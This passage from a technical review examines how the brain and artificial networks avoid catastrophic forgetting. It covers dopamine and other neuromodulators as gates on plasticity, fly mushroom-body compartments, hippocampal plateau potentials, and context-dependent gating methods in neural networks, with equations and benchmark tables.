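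If so, closeness in time would help determine which branch changes. A branch that has just learned would remain easy to recruit for a while, so whatever the animal experienced next would tend to be stored there. Timing is a crude guide to whether two experiences are related. It would allow transfer between related events, much as Hiratani's probe trial keeps the old gate for a similar task, but it would go wrong when unrelated events happened close together. The brain seems to need separate branches for forward and backward running even when they are learned close together, and there the SST cells may have to override the tendency to share.

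## Neuromodulators: broadcast signals and how they reach chosen targets

Inhibition on a branch can influence which synapses change, but the brain also needs a signal for when to learn. Neuromodulators are the usual candidates. Small groups of cells release dopamine, acetylcholine, noradrenaline or serotonin over large parts of the brain, often in response to a reward, a punishment or a surprise. Because these chemicals spread so widely, they seem poorly suited to protecting particular synapses during continual learning.

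### The three-factor rule

A spike lasts about a millisecond, while a reward may come seconds after the action that earned it. By then the activity that produced the action has ended, so a synapse needs some way to remember that it was involved. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a family of rules that provide one. When the sending and receiving cells are active together, the synapse does not change at once. It acquires a short-lived mark, the eligibility trace, and its weight changes only if a modulatory signal arrives before the mark fades:

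$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, M\, e_{ij}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $e_{ij}$ is the trace at the synapse from cell $j$ to cell $i$, and $M$ is the modulatory signal, or third factor. The first two factors are the activities of the two cells, which together set the trace. $M$ has no index because every synapse receives the same value. If $M$ is zero, no weight changes however active the cells are, but the cells still transmit signals as before. $M$ therefore acts as a gate on plasticity.

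Suppose joint activity of two cells sets a trace at their synapse to 1, which then decays to $\exp(-t/\tau)$ after $t$ seconds, with $\tau = 1$ second. Let $\eta$ be 0.1, and suppose a brief pulse of dopamine sets $M$ to 1. If the pulse arrives after half a second, the trace is 0.61 and the weight grows by 0.061. If it arrives after four seconds, the trace is 0.018 and the weight grows by 0.002. A neighboring synapse whose cells were not active together has no trace, so its weight does not change in either case.

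$M$ can also be negative. Many models set it to the reward received minus the reward expected, so if an expected treat fails to arrive, $M$ might be $-1$. If that signal came half a second after the joint activity, the same synapse would weaken by 0.061.

Gerstner and colleagues use the example of a baby who grabs at a milk bottle and succeeds on the third try. If the tries are one second apart and the milk arrives one second after the last, a $\tau$ of 0.1 seconds would leave a trace of only 0.00005 from even the successful try when the milk arrives. With a $\tau$ of 10 seconds, the three traces would be 0.74, 0.82 and 0.90, and the baby would learn the failed movements almost as well as the successful one. Theorists therefore predicted that traces for learning simple actions would last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds, well before anyone had measured one directly in a mammal.

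### A narrow window for dopamine

Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured the window in slices of mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that is central to learning from reward. They used a laser to release glutamate at a single spine and made the cell fire three spikes 10 milliseconds later. They repeated this pairing ten times within a second and used blue light to make nearby fibers release dopamine for 0.3 seconds. They ran the sequence 15 times at each of several delays between the pairing and the dopamine release, then measured how much the spine had grown, since larger spines generally carry stronger synapses.

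Growth peaked when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of the pairing. Dopamine one second before the pairing, or five seconds after it began, did not help. The published abstract gives the window as 0.3 to 2 seconds, but in Yagishita's doctoral thesis on the experiment, only the delays of 0.6 and 1 second differed reliably from no dopamine, with 20 to 48 spines at each delay.

According to the thesis, spikes let calcium into the dendrite, and dopamine arriving just afterward works with that calcium to activate an enzyme called protein kinase A. In the thin outer branches, other enzymes quickly destroy the messenger molecule that links dopamine to the kinase, so dopamine without earlier spikes has little effect there. Protein kinase A became active throughout the stimulated cell's dendrites, whether or not a given spine had received glutamate. A different enzyme, CaMKII, became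 active mainly in the stimulated spine, and only that spine grew. Glutamate thus determined where changes occurred during the period when dopamine allowed the cell to learn.

Dopamine did not change how much calcium entered the spine. Unlike disinhibition, it acts after the signal has arrived, and this is some of the clearest evidence that the brain gates plasticity itself.

Noradrenaline appears to control the strengthening of synapses, and serotonin their weakening. Gerstner and colleagues describe slices of visual and prefrontal cortex in which synapses strengthened if the sending cell fired first and noradrenaline followed within about five seconds. The synapses weakened if the receiving cell fired first and serotonin followed within about two and a half seconds. Each synapse would then carry separate traces for strengthening and weakening.

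However, a synapse can change even when a modulator is absent. In slices of hippocampus, pairing the cells in the reverse order weakened synapses without dopamine, but strengthened them if dopamine was present or arrived up to a minute later. Stronger inhibition similarly switches the direction of learning in the models described earlier.

### Acetylcholine and the map of sound

Neighboring cells in the primary auditory cortex respond best to neighboring tones, so the cortex forms a map of tones. Kilgard and Merzenich (1998), in *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, used this map to test whether a modulatory signal can determine what the cortex learns. They implanted adult rats with an electrode in the nucleus basalis, which supplies the cortex with acetylcholine, and stimulated it several hundred times a day while a tone played. The rats were awake and free to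 move, and they had no task.

After four weeks, the region of the map that responded to the paired tone had expanded greatly. Tones that the rats heard just as often without the stimulation had no such effect. Kilgard (1998) reported in the dissertation *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex* that destroying the acetylcholine cells in the nucleus basalis prevented the reorganization. This control was needed because an electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip.

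The sounds paired with the stimulation also determined whether cells became more sharply tuned, more broadly tuned, or neither. Sounds that pulsed 15 times a second made cells better at following rapid pulses, while five pulses a second made them worse. Acetylcholine evidently marked the moment as important, and the sounds determined what the cortex learned. The interneurons discussed earlier probably contribute to the effect, since Froemke (2007) found that such pairing reduced inhibition within seconds and then increased excitation, both only for the paired sound.

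Attention seems to do something similar in animals working on a task. Kilgard describes an experiment in which two groups of monkeys received the same sounds and touches. One group had to respond to changes in the sound and the other to changes in the touch. After several weeks, each group showed changes only in the map of the sense it had attended to.

These experiments are good evidence that the third factor determines whether the cortex changes, but they provide no evidence that it protects existing tuning. The map has a limited area, so an enlarged region for one tone probably took over cells that had been tuned to others. The animal can therefore still lose some of its older tuning when the gate opens for an important sound.

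### One signal and millions of synapses

The broadcast form of the rule is poorly suited to preventing forgetting because $M$ multiplies every synapse's trace by the same number. In the two-weight network, both inputs are active during task B, so the traces on the two synapses are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. Whatever the size or sign of $M$, the weights can move only along that direction, so a network that learns B ends up exactly where plain gradient descent took it. To spare task A, which uses only the first input, the signal would have to reach the second synapse but not the first.

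A single signal also cannot correct different cells in different directions. If two output cells are active together, and one should have been more active and the other less, a positive $M$ strengthens the active synapses on both and a negative $M$ weakens them on both. With enough trials, random differences in the cells' activity would reveal which had helped, but this takes longer as the number of cells grows. Rossbroich and Zenke cite work arguing that global neuromodulation is not enough for large networks to learn complicated tasks.

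Gerstner and colleagues address the objection by letting the third factor vary from cell to cell. In one version, every cell receives the same chemical but responds in its own way, so $M$ becomes $h_i(M)$, where $h_i$ describes cell $i$'s response. In another, each cell receives its own signal, $M_i$. Backpropagation corresponds to the second version, where $M_i$ is cell $i$'s share of the error.

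Differences in receptors could produce the cell-by-cell response. In Yagishita's slices, blocking D1 dopamine receptors prevented the spines from growing, while blocking D2 receptors did not. The recorded cells carried D1 receptors, but other striatal cells carry D2 receptors, so the same release of dopamine could affect two neighboring cells quite differently. In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) cite modeling work by Liu and colleagues (2021) that used neuron-specific neuromodulation to work out which cells in a spiking network deserved credit for a result.

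Receptors seem better suited to dividing cells into a few stable groups than to keeping tasks apart. If a cell carries the same receptors during forward and backward running, it will respond to dopamine the same way during both. Receptors could keep one task away from some cells only if the tasks already used different cell types.

The signal can also be local because the fibers that carry it end in particular places, as is partly true of dopamine in mammals. *Formation of an auditory sensory representation in posterior striatum* (2025), a study of gerbils learning to respond to sounds, notes that dopamine release in the rear striatum is concentrated in the zone that handles hearing. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors in the rear striatum slowed learning of the task, and one that activates them improved it. The researchers propose that dopamine opens a brief window in which the circuit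 can learn the task. Limiting the signal to one brain region is still far too coarse to separate two sounds.

### The fly's compartments

The clearest case of a targeted neuromodulator comes from the fruit fly. Flies learn about smells in a structure called the mushroom body, where each odor activates only a small share of about 2,000 Kenyon cells. The long fibers of these cells run side by side through 15 compartments, and in each compartment they contact a few output neurons that push the fly toward or away from an odor. About 20 types of dopamine neuron also reach the mushroom body, and each type serves one compartment or a small set of them.

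When an odor and dopamine coincide in a compartment, the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto the output neurons there weaken. Punishment sends dopamine to compartments whose output neurons promote approach. These neurons then respond less to the odor, so the neurons that promote avoidance outweigh them and the fly avoids the odor. Reward sends dopamine to compartments whose output neurons promote avoidance, which makes the odor attractive.

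Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) recorded the change at these synapses in *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila*. Pairing an odor with activation of particular dopamine neurons weakened the output neuron's response to that odor and made the flies avoid it. The effect depended on the order of the two events and stayed within those dopamine neurons' own compartments. Glenn Turner, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that synaptic strength dropped by about 80% on average.

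The experiment also showed that learning about one odor affects another to the extent that the two activate the same Kenyon cells. If each odor activates 100 of the 2,000 cells at random, two odors share about five cells. If learning about one odor then weakens its synapses by 80%, the output neuron's response to the other falls by only about 4%. If the odors share 50 cells, it falls by 40%. The location of the dopamine therefore determines which kind of lesson the synapses store, and the sparse activity of the Kenyon cells determines which odor the lesson concerns. When two odors both predict a shock, the lessons are stored in the same compartments, and only the sparse activity keeps them apart.

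Compartments also differ in how they learn. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, made selected dopamine neurons sensitive to red light and put groups of about 20 flies in a small round arena. An odor filled the arena for a minute while pulses of red light activated the neurons, without real reward or punishment. Later, the researchers put the trained odor in two quarters of the arena and a different odor in the other two, and counted the flies in each. The table compares three of the compartments they tested.

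| Compartment | After one minute of training | How long the memory lasts | Later burst of dopamine without odor | Two lessons in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ1pedc | Strong avoidance | Mostly gone after a day | Nearly erases it | Keeps only the latest |
| α3 | Barely any avoidance | Four days after ten spaced sessions | Little effect on a one-day memory | Not tested |
| α1 | Attraction | Still attractive after a day | Little effect | Keeps both |

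Even a precise gate may not prevent forgetting. The dopamine neurons of the γ1pedc compartment act on a small, well-defined group of synapses, yet flies trained with them on one pair of odors and then on another remembered only the second pair. The reason may be that dopamine also acts on inactive synapses. Aso and Rubin suggest that a dopamine burst without odor restores synapses that earlier training had weakened. If so, each new round of training would weaken the synapses for its own odor and restore those for the previous one. This would not happen under the three-factor rule, because a synapse without a trace does not change.

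Even the direction of learning depended on timing. Dopamine in γ1pedc within about 30 seconds after the start of an odor made the flies avoid it, but dopamine 20 to 60 seconds before the odor made them like it. This makes sense if the flies learned to associate the odor with the end of something unpleasant.

Forgetting an outdated warning may be useful, and the fly seems to have some compartments that replace old memories and others that retain them. In γ1pedc, memories form quickly and new ones replace old ones, while in α3 they form only after repeated training but then last. This resembles the proposal that mammals have a fast and a slow learning system, but in the fly the two can learn in parallel from the same odor.

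Aso and Rubin did not know what makes the compartments differ. Aso, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons*, later found that some of the dopamine neurons also release nitric oxide, which helps to give their memories different dynamics. So the third factor may be a mixture that varies between compartments. Control may be finer still, since *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* (2023) reports that contacts on the same fiber can change in opposite directions, depending on how strongly each responded beforehand.

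A fly's dopamine neuron gates plasticity in a chosen place, but it can also change what the animal is doing at the time. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* (2025) reports that activating reward neurons can repel flies immediately, even though it makes the accompanying odor attractive later. The researchers suggest that dopamine neurons excite the output neurons directly while weakening the synapses onto them. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, likewise found that single dopamine neurons affected several behaviours, including learning that a cue means safety, recalling memories and movement.

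### Instructions for single cells in the hippocampus

In the mammalian hippocampus, the signal that enables plasticity can act on single cells, although this signal is not a neuromodulator. Many cells in area CA1 are place cells, which fire when the animal is in one particular spot, the cell's place field. A silent cell can acquire a place field in a single pass if its outer dendrites produce a plateau potential, a calcium-driven voltage that lasts much longer than a spike. The plateau strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds of it. Researchers call this behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, and Gerstner and colleagues suggest that the plateau could count as a third factor.

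In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* (2023), Fan, Kim and colleagues used light to activate individual CA1 cells whenever a mouse reached a certain place in a virtual environment, and those cells went on to represent that place.

In normal learning, the instruction seems to come from the entorhinal cortex, which sends excitatory fibers to the outer dendrites where plateaus begin. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (Grienberger and Magee, 2022), mice ran on a 180-centimeter belt with a reward at a fixed spot. As the mice learned the spot, the density of place cells near it more than doubled. In eight mice, the researchers used light to quiet the entorhinal cells that project to the recorded part of CA1 whenever the animal was within 18 centimeters of the reward. The extra place cells did not appear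 in these mice, but they did in six control mice that received the same light and lacked the light-sensitive protein.

The entorhinal signal also depended on which features of the environment mattered. When a flashing light 50 centimeters before the reward was the only landmark, the number of entorhinal fibers most active around the light rose to about four times its earlier level. CA1 place cells then clustered most densely at the light instead of the reward.

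Grienberger and Magee then asked whether the signal encodes an error or a target. An error signal should fade as the mouse learns, but the entorhinal activity stayed steady while fewer and fewer new place cells formed. They propose that the entorhinal input conveys to each cell what the population should represent, while inhibitory cells convey what the population currently represents. A plateau becomes more likely where excitation exceeds inhibition. In that scheme, the plateau is an error signal specific to one cell, the $M_i$ that a broadcast chemical cannot supply.

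The silencing experiment shows that the entorhinal input is necessary. The evidence for the rest of the scheme comes from recordings and a model, and the source of the inhibitory signal is unknown. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues (2026) found that entorhinal input also influences how quickly CA1 cells come to represent information unrelated to location.

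### From gated learning to lasting memory

Most of this evidence concerns new learning. The mouse slices contained no earlier memory to lose, and the rats with enlarged tone maps had no old skill to test. Grienberger and Magee deliberately affected only a small group of entorhinal cells so that the mice would keep running and licking normally. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra place cells improved memory or disturbed an older one. Mei and colleagues, who hope to build neuromodulation into artificial networks for continual learning, acknowledge that the link between experiment and theory is still limited.

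Another of Aso and Rubin's fly experiments comes closest to testing retention. They activated the dopamine neurons of α1 and γ1pedc together while the flies smelled a single odor, which taught the flies both to like the odor and to avoid it. The flies strongly avoided the odor when tested immediately afterward, but were attracted to it a day later. The simplest explanation is that the two memories formed in separate compartments and the avoidance faded first. The attraction survived even though the flies had learned to avoid the same odor, as one would hope if gating keeps synaptic changes separate.

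But the flies learned both lessons at the same time. Aso and Rubin also trained normal flies in sequence, pairing an odor with sugar and, a day later, the same odor with a shock. The flies readily switched to avoiding the odor. Because the final test came right after the shock, it could not show whether they still had the sugar memory.

A stronger experiment would first teach the flies to like an odor through α1 and then teach them to avoid it. The second lesson would release dopamine only in γ1pedc in one group, and in both γ1pedc and α1 in the other. If the attraction returned after a few days in the first group but not in the second, confining the dopamine would have protected the older memory.

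## Switching units on and off by task

A programmer can separate two tasks in an artificial network by switching off a different set of units for each. This kind of activity gate takes only a few lines of code, and researchers have tested it on hundreds of tasks in a row. It is cruder than confining dopamine to one compartment of a fly's brain, which would keep two lessons on separate synapses.

### Why a silent unit keeps its weights

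Let a hidden unit $i$ receive signals $x_j$ through weights $w_{ij}$, and let $m_i$ be its gate, 1 for on and 0 for off. The unit's activity is

$$h_i = m_i\, f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big)$$

where $f$ is its response function. Backpropagation then computes the unit's error signal $\delta_i$ from the error signals $\delta_k$ of the units it feeds, through its outgoing weights $v_{ki}$:

$$\delta_i = m_i\, f'\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big)\sum_k v_{ki}\,\delta_k$$

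The weights on the two sides of the unit change by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_i\, x_j \qquad\qquad \Delta v_{ki} = -\eta\,\delta_k\, h_i$$

If a unit's gate is shut, its error signal is zero, so its incoming weights stay the same. Its activity is also zero, so its outgoing weights stay the same. Switching off a unit therefore protects every weight attached to it, without a separate rule for plasticity.

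Switching units off lowers transfer, as in Hiratani's model, because the network cannot use what the silent units had learned to detect. Gating only plasticity keeps those features in use, but random plasticity gating did not reduce forgetting in that model.

### Random masks

*Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization* (Masse, Grant and Freedman, 2018) was inspired by Cichon and Gan's finding that mice use different dendritic branches for different tasks. The paper's method is simpler, switching off whole units instead of branches. It picks a random 80% of the hidden units once for each task, then sets their activity to zero whenever the network trains on that task or is given it again.

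They also combined this gating with stabilization, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They used two versions, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, which differ in how they estimate a weight's importance.

The main test was a series of 100 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels of every picture shuffled in its own fixed pattern. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units each. A harder test split ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, into 100 tasks of ten categories each. The same ten output units stood for different categories in each task. The early layers of this network had learned from other photographs beforehand and stayed fixed. Only the two layers after them had gates. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over all 100 tasks at the end of training. Guessing would score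 10 percent on either test.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.1 | 10.5 |
| Random gating alone | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation alone | 70.8 | 11.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence alone | 82.3 | 12.3 |
| Synaptic intelligence, with the task label as an extra input | 89.6 | 42.7 |
| Random gating and elastic weight consolidation | 95.4 | 52.4 |
| Random gating and synaptic intelligence | 95.4 | 50.7 |
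| Learning each task with no need to remember it | 98.5 | 56.5 |

After ten digit tasks, gating alone reached 97.1% accuracy, about the same as synaptic intelligence alone. Over 500 tasks, gating combined with synaptic intelligence still averaged 90.7%, while synaptic intelligence alone fell to 54.9%.

Much of the benefit on the photographs comes from the task label itself. Giving the label to a stabilized network as an ordinary input, with no gate, raised its accuracy from 12.3% to 42.7%. Masse and colleagues also tried a network with 1,000 output units, one per category, and silenced the 990 that did not belong to the current task. With elastic weight consolidation and no gates on the hidden units, this network reached 54.9%, slightly more than any of the gated networks with ten outputs. Silencing outputs is also a form of activity gating, and it may be enough where a network can have separate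 outputs for every task.

### How much two masks overlap

If each task's random mask keeps a fraction $q$ of units on, a unit is on in both of two tasks with probability $q^2$. With $q = 0.2$ and 2,000 units in a layer, each task uses 400 units and two tasks share about 80, give or take 7.

Tasks overlap less in the weights between the two hidden layers, because a task uses such a weight only when the units at both ends are on. A task uses $q^2$, or 4%, of these weights, and any later task reopens 4% of those. The inputs and outputs have no gates, so the other weights depend on only one hidden unit, and a later task reopens 20% of those that an earlier task used. The chance that at least one of $n$ later tasks reopens a weight is $1-(1-q^2)^n$ between the hidden layers and $1-(1-q)^n$ elsewhere.

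| Weights | In use during one task | Reopened within 9 later tasks | Reopened within 99 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 20% | 87% | Almost all |
| First to second hidden layer | 4% | 31% | 98% |
| Second hidden layer to output | 20% | 87% | Almost all |

Masks that share few units delay interference between tasks but do not prevent it. Training on ten tasks did little damage, even though most of the first task's input weights had become open to change again. This was partly because shuffling the pixels creates only mild conflict between tasks. By the hundredth task, an input weight used for the first had been open to change during about twenty later tasks.

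Leaving fewer units on would reduce the overlap but also give each task a smaller network to learn with. On the digits, leaving between 13% and 20% of the units on gave the best results.

Stabilization protects the weights that the masks make available for change again. The masks, in turn, solve a problem with stabilization, which makes the network harder to change as more weights become important to earlier tasks. Masse and colleagues measured this while each network learned its hundredth task. Between the hidden layers, the network with both masks and synaptic intelligence moved its weights nearly seven times as far as the network with synaptic intelligence alone. When they multiplied each weight's movement by its importance, however, the total for the network with masks was only a sixth as large. That network still had a reserve of little-used weights, where it did most of its new learning.

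The combination also worked in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, which lets it hold information over time. The network had 256 memory cells and learned 20 tasks from neuroscience laboratories in sequence, such as looking in the direction that dots were moving or in the opposite direction. With synaptic intelligence and the task label as an extra input, it averaged 80.0% accuracy and scored 43.1% on its worst task. With synaptic intelligence and random gating, it averaged 98.2% and scored 92.9% on its worst task. It averaged 96.4% when it learned from rewards instead of correct answers. Masse and colleagues did not report gating alone for these tasks, so these results show only that the combination beats stabilization with a label.

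They also acknowledged that their method probably does not support transfer, because the masks do not depend on whether two tasks are similar. They suggested that a better context signal would switch on the groups of units that a new task could reuse.

### Branches that respond to context

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, let the network learn its own masks by giving each unit a set of artificial dendritic branches. The unit's ordinary weights $w$ respond to the input $x$. Each branch $j$ has separate weights $u_j$ that respond to a list of numbers $c$ describing the context. The branch with the strongest response, positive or negative, scales the whole unit:

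$$\hat{y} = (w^{\mathsf T}x + b)\;\sigma\big(u_{j^*}^{\mathsf T}c\big), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \big|u_j^{\mathsf T}c\big|$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose the input drives a unit to 2. If its branches respond to the context with 3, −1 and 0.5, the rule picks the first branch, whose response has the largest absolute value, and the unit's output is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. If another context gives −4, 1 and 0.2, the rule picks the first branch again, but the output falls to 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If the rule ignored absolute value and picked the largest response, it would pick 1 and the unit would stay mostly on.

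Only the small share of units with the highest outputs in each layer (5% in the continual-learning tests) then pass on a signal. Gradient descent changes only these units' weights, and among each unit's branches it changes only the one that responded most strongly.

These branches only partly resemble biological ones. In the assembly model of Onasch and colleagues, the synapses that store a memory sit on the branch that the context opens. In the network of Iyer and colleagues, the branches hold only the weights that recognize contexts, and all contexts share the ordinary weights $w$. If a unit wins in two tasks, both tasks change its ordinary weights. Most of the protection must therefore come from the competition between units, and accuracy did drop sharply when Iyer and colleagues let more units win. The network also did much worse with only competition or only branches than with both.

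On the shuffled digits, the network averaged 94.6% after 10 tasks and 81.4% after 100. Random gating alone had scored higher on 10 tasks and much lower on 100. Adding synaptic intelligence raised the network's result on 100 tasks to 91.6%, below the 95.4% that random masks reached with stabilization. The comparison is not quite fair, because random masks require the task's identity at test time and Iyer's network does not.

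The network needed a very large number of weights to do this. Each of its 4,096 hidden units had one branch per task, and each branch had 784 weights, one per pixel. For 100 tasks, that is about 321 million branch weights, compared with 2.9 million ordinary ones. Using a separate copy of the ordinary network for each task would take 291 million weights and would prevent all forgetting, provided that the same context signal picked the copy. The digit experiments therefore show that the network can learn to gate itself, but not that it needs fewer weights than separate networks.

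In another test, a simulated robot arm learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object, with the skills mixed together throughout training. The network with branches succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network with slightly more weights and 73.1% for an even larger one. Skills can interfere with each other even when a network practices them together, though this test did not involve forgetting in the usual sense.

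Later experiments with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, also suggest that such a gate depends on having a branch for each task. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reports that, on 50 shuffled-digit tasks, a gate that used the supplied task label to select branches reached 94.1% accuracy with 50 branches per unit, 83.5% with 25 and 54.3% with 10. Random gating of whole units reached at most 84.3%.

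### Who supplies the task label?

The main objection to activity gating is that the network must be told which task it faces, in testing as well as in training, and tasks outside a laboratory are seldom labelled.

A task label can also reveal part of the answer. In the class-incremental setting, a network that has learned the digits in pairs must name any of the ten, and the label "2 or 3" would rule out eight of them. In the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, a gated network that was given the right pair picked the right digit 99% of the time. If another mechanism had to infer the pair and was right with probability $p$, the overall accuracy would be $0.99p$, because the wrong pair never contains the right digit. Most of the difficulty in this setting is therefore in inferring the pair, which the mechanism would have to get right about nine times in ten to match the 88.8% accuracy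 that replay reached.

Iyer and colleagues infer the context from the statistics of the input. While the network trains on a task, their program averages the task's pictures into one prototype. At test time, the program uses the prototype nearest to the new picture as the context. This puts the network in the harder domain-incremental setting.

In a stricter version, the network gets no labels during training either. The program uses a statistical test to compare each new batch of pictures with the earlier ones. It adds the batch to an existing prototype if the two are similar and otherwise starts a new one. Accuracy hardly changed on 10 tasks (94.3%) but fell from 81.4% to 76.9% on 100 tasks.

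The method assumes that all the pictures in a batch come from the same task. Its statistical test also requires keeping the earlier training pictures in memory, and a program could replay those pictures instead. Shuffled pixels are also an easy case for prototypes, because every picture in a task shares the same unusual arrangement of dark and light areas. Iyer and colleagues did not test the class-incremental setting, where a prototype for "2 or 3" would have to match every 2 and no 1.

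### Learned gates and plasticity that freezes

*Context selectivity with dynamic availability enables lifelong continual learning* (Barry, Gerstner and Bellec, 2023) combines an activity gate with a plasticity gate. Each unit has a separate gating weight for every context, and the network learns these weights by ordinary gradient descent. The gates can take any value between 0 and 1, so similar tasks can share units.

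The plasticity gate is a number $A$ between 0 and 1, called the availability, which multiplies the learning rate of all the weights into a unit. After each training step it changes to

$$A \leftarrow A\,\big(1 - \eta_A(\mu - \varepsilon)\big)$$

and stops at 0 or 1 if it would go past them. Here $\mu$ is the unit's relevance, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the unit disappeared, scaled so that the average unit in a layer has a relevance of 1. The threshold $\varepsilon$ separates units that freeze from units that thaw, and $\eta_A$ sets the speed. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\eta_A = 0.01$, a unit whose relevance is 5 loses 4% of its availability at every step, and after 100 steps it has 1.7% left. If the unit then becomes useless, it regains 1% per step and needs about 410 steps to recover. Highly relevant units thus freeze quickly and thaw slowly.

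The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on series of 100 digit tasks of three kinds. In the last two rows, the network had to detect task changes itself.

| Method | Shuffled pixels | Rotated pictures | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 26.3 | 69.7 | 13.4 |
| Freezing alone | 18.7 | 48.3 | 11.1 |
| Learned gates alone | 55.1 | 71.6 | 62.1 |
| Gates and freezing, no thawing ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 73.6 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
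| Gates, freezing and thawing ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 95.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

Neither freezing nor learned gates alone worked as well as the two combined, as was true of random masks and stabilization. Freezing alone was worse than no remedy, probably because the early tasks used most of the units and left few free to learn. Learned gates alone lost a great deal of accuracy. These networks had four hidden layers of 5,000 units, while the network tested with random masks and stabilization was half as deep and less than half as wide, so the scores do not show that learned gates with freezing are the better method.

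The learned gates recovered some transfer between tasks. On the rotated digits, tasks with similar angles came to use similar gates, and the network learned each new task slightly better than a separate network did (by 0.7% with thawing). On shuffled pixels, where the tasks share little, it learned each new task slightly worse than a separate network did.

To infer the context, the program checks for a sudden rise in the loss. It then tries the gates of every earlier context, keeps one if it brings the loss back down, and otherwise starts a new context. With thawing, accuracy on shuffled pixels was almost the same without labels (95.7%) as with them (96.0%). Without thawing, it fell from 92.4% to 73.6%, because the frozen network could no longer learn new tasks well enough for the program to detect the next change. The program also treated rotations by nearly equal angles as one task, which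 is arguably sensible.

However, a program can calculate a loss only if it has the right answer, so the detector suits a learner that receives labeled examples of one task for some time before the next begins. It cannot choose the gates for a single unlabeled picture, which the class-incremental setting requires. Barry and colleagues report 99.98% accuracy on the digits in pairs, but each question was a choice between two digits.

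They also added gates to BERT, a language model from 2018 with far fewer weights than today's, and trained it to judge reviews of 19 products, one product at a time. Its accuracy was 49.6% with ordinary training and 89.3% with gates, compared with 91.9% for training on all the products together. The gated model's accuracy on earlier products rose slightly as it learned later ones. The researchers froze the attention layers, so the test shows only that gates can help part of a language model adapt.

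In the simplest version of the method, a unit's relevance is the square of its activity, and the network still scored above 97% in the smaller tests with ten digit tasks. If neurons follow a similar rule, one that fires much more than its neighbors for a long time should become harder to change, and one that stays quiet should become plastic again. A physiologist could test this with a standard procedure for strengthening synapses. Unlike the disinhibitory circuits in the cortex, this gate closes according to the cell's own past activity.

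### A gate that forms by association

People seem to have less trouble than networks when tasks come one after another, and they sometimes do better that way. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, modeled an experiment in which volunteers decided which trees to plant in two gardens. Only the number of leaves mattered in the north garden, and only the number of branches mattered in the south garden. Each trial included a picture of the garden. Volunteers who had practiced one garden at a time did better on a final mixed test than those who had practiced both in random order. The difference was modest (p = 0.022), but an ordinary network did much worse when trained on one garden at a time.

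The researchers added two features to a small network with 100 hidden units and two task units, one for each garden. One was an extra learning step, known as Hebbian learning, that strengthens the connection between a task unit and a hidden unit when they are active together. A decay keeps the weights from growing without limit.

This rule produces gating because the two task units are never on together. Relative to their averages, the task units' activities are (0.5, −0.5) in the north garden and (−0.5, 0.5) in the south. A hidden unit whose weights from the task units are 0.2 and 0.1 therefore receives 0.05 in the north and −0.05 in the south. Multiplying each response by the activity that caused it gives a weight change proportional to (0.025, −0.025) in both gardens, so the first weight rises and the second falls. Eventually the weights have opposite signs, and the task input excites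 the hidden unit in the north garden and inhibits it in the south.

When the network learned one garden after the other, this step was enough to keep it from forgetting the first. A gate that the researchers had set by hand gave the same result.

The other feature makes the task signal sluggish. On each trial $t$, the network receives a mixture of the current label $x_t$ and the previous mixture:

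$$\bar{x}_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,\bar{x}_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the signal on the first trial after a switch still refers to the old garden, but by the fourth trial only 6% does. In long blocks, the signal therefore nearly always refers almost entirely to the current garden. When the gardens alternate at random, it nearly always mixes the two, and the network tends to learn a single compromise rule for both. Volunteers who had practiced in random order made the same kind of error, letting the irrelevant feature of the tree influence their choices.

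The model reproduces these patterns well, but that does not establish that people use this gate, because other mechanisms might lead to the same choices. The model is also fragile. Its two learning steps need careful balancing, and it forgot more when the blocks were longer, although it still did better than a network without the Hebbian step when the blocks were twice as long.

The Hebbian rule finds the context only if the task signal is the largest source of variation in the input. When Flesch and colleagues used the original pictures of trees, the task signal was not the largest source, and training became unstable. The model worked again when they applied the Hebbian step only to the weights from the two task units. This change told the network which inputs were the context, so it had to learn only how to use them. They also tested just two tasks, with an explicit cue on every trial,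 which is far from the class-incremental setting.

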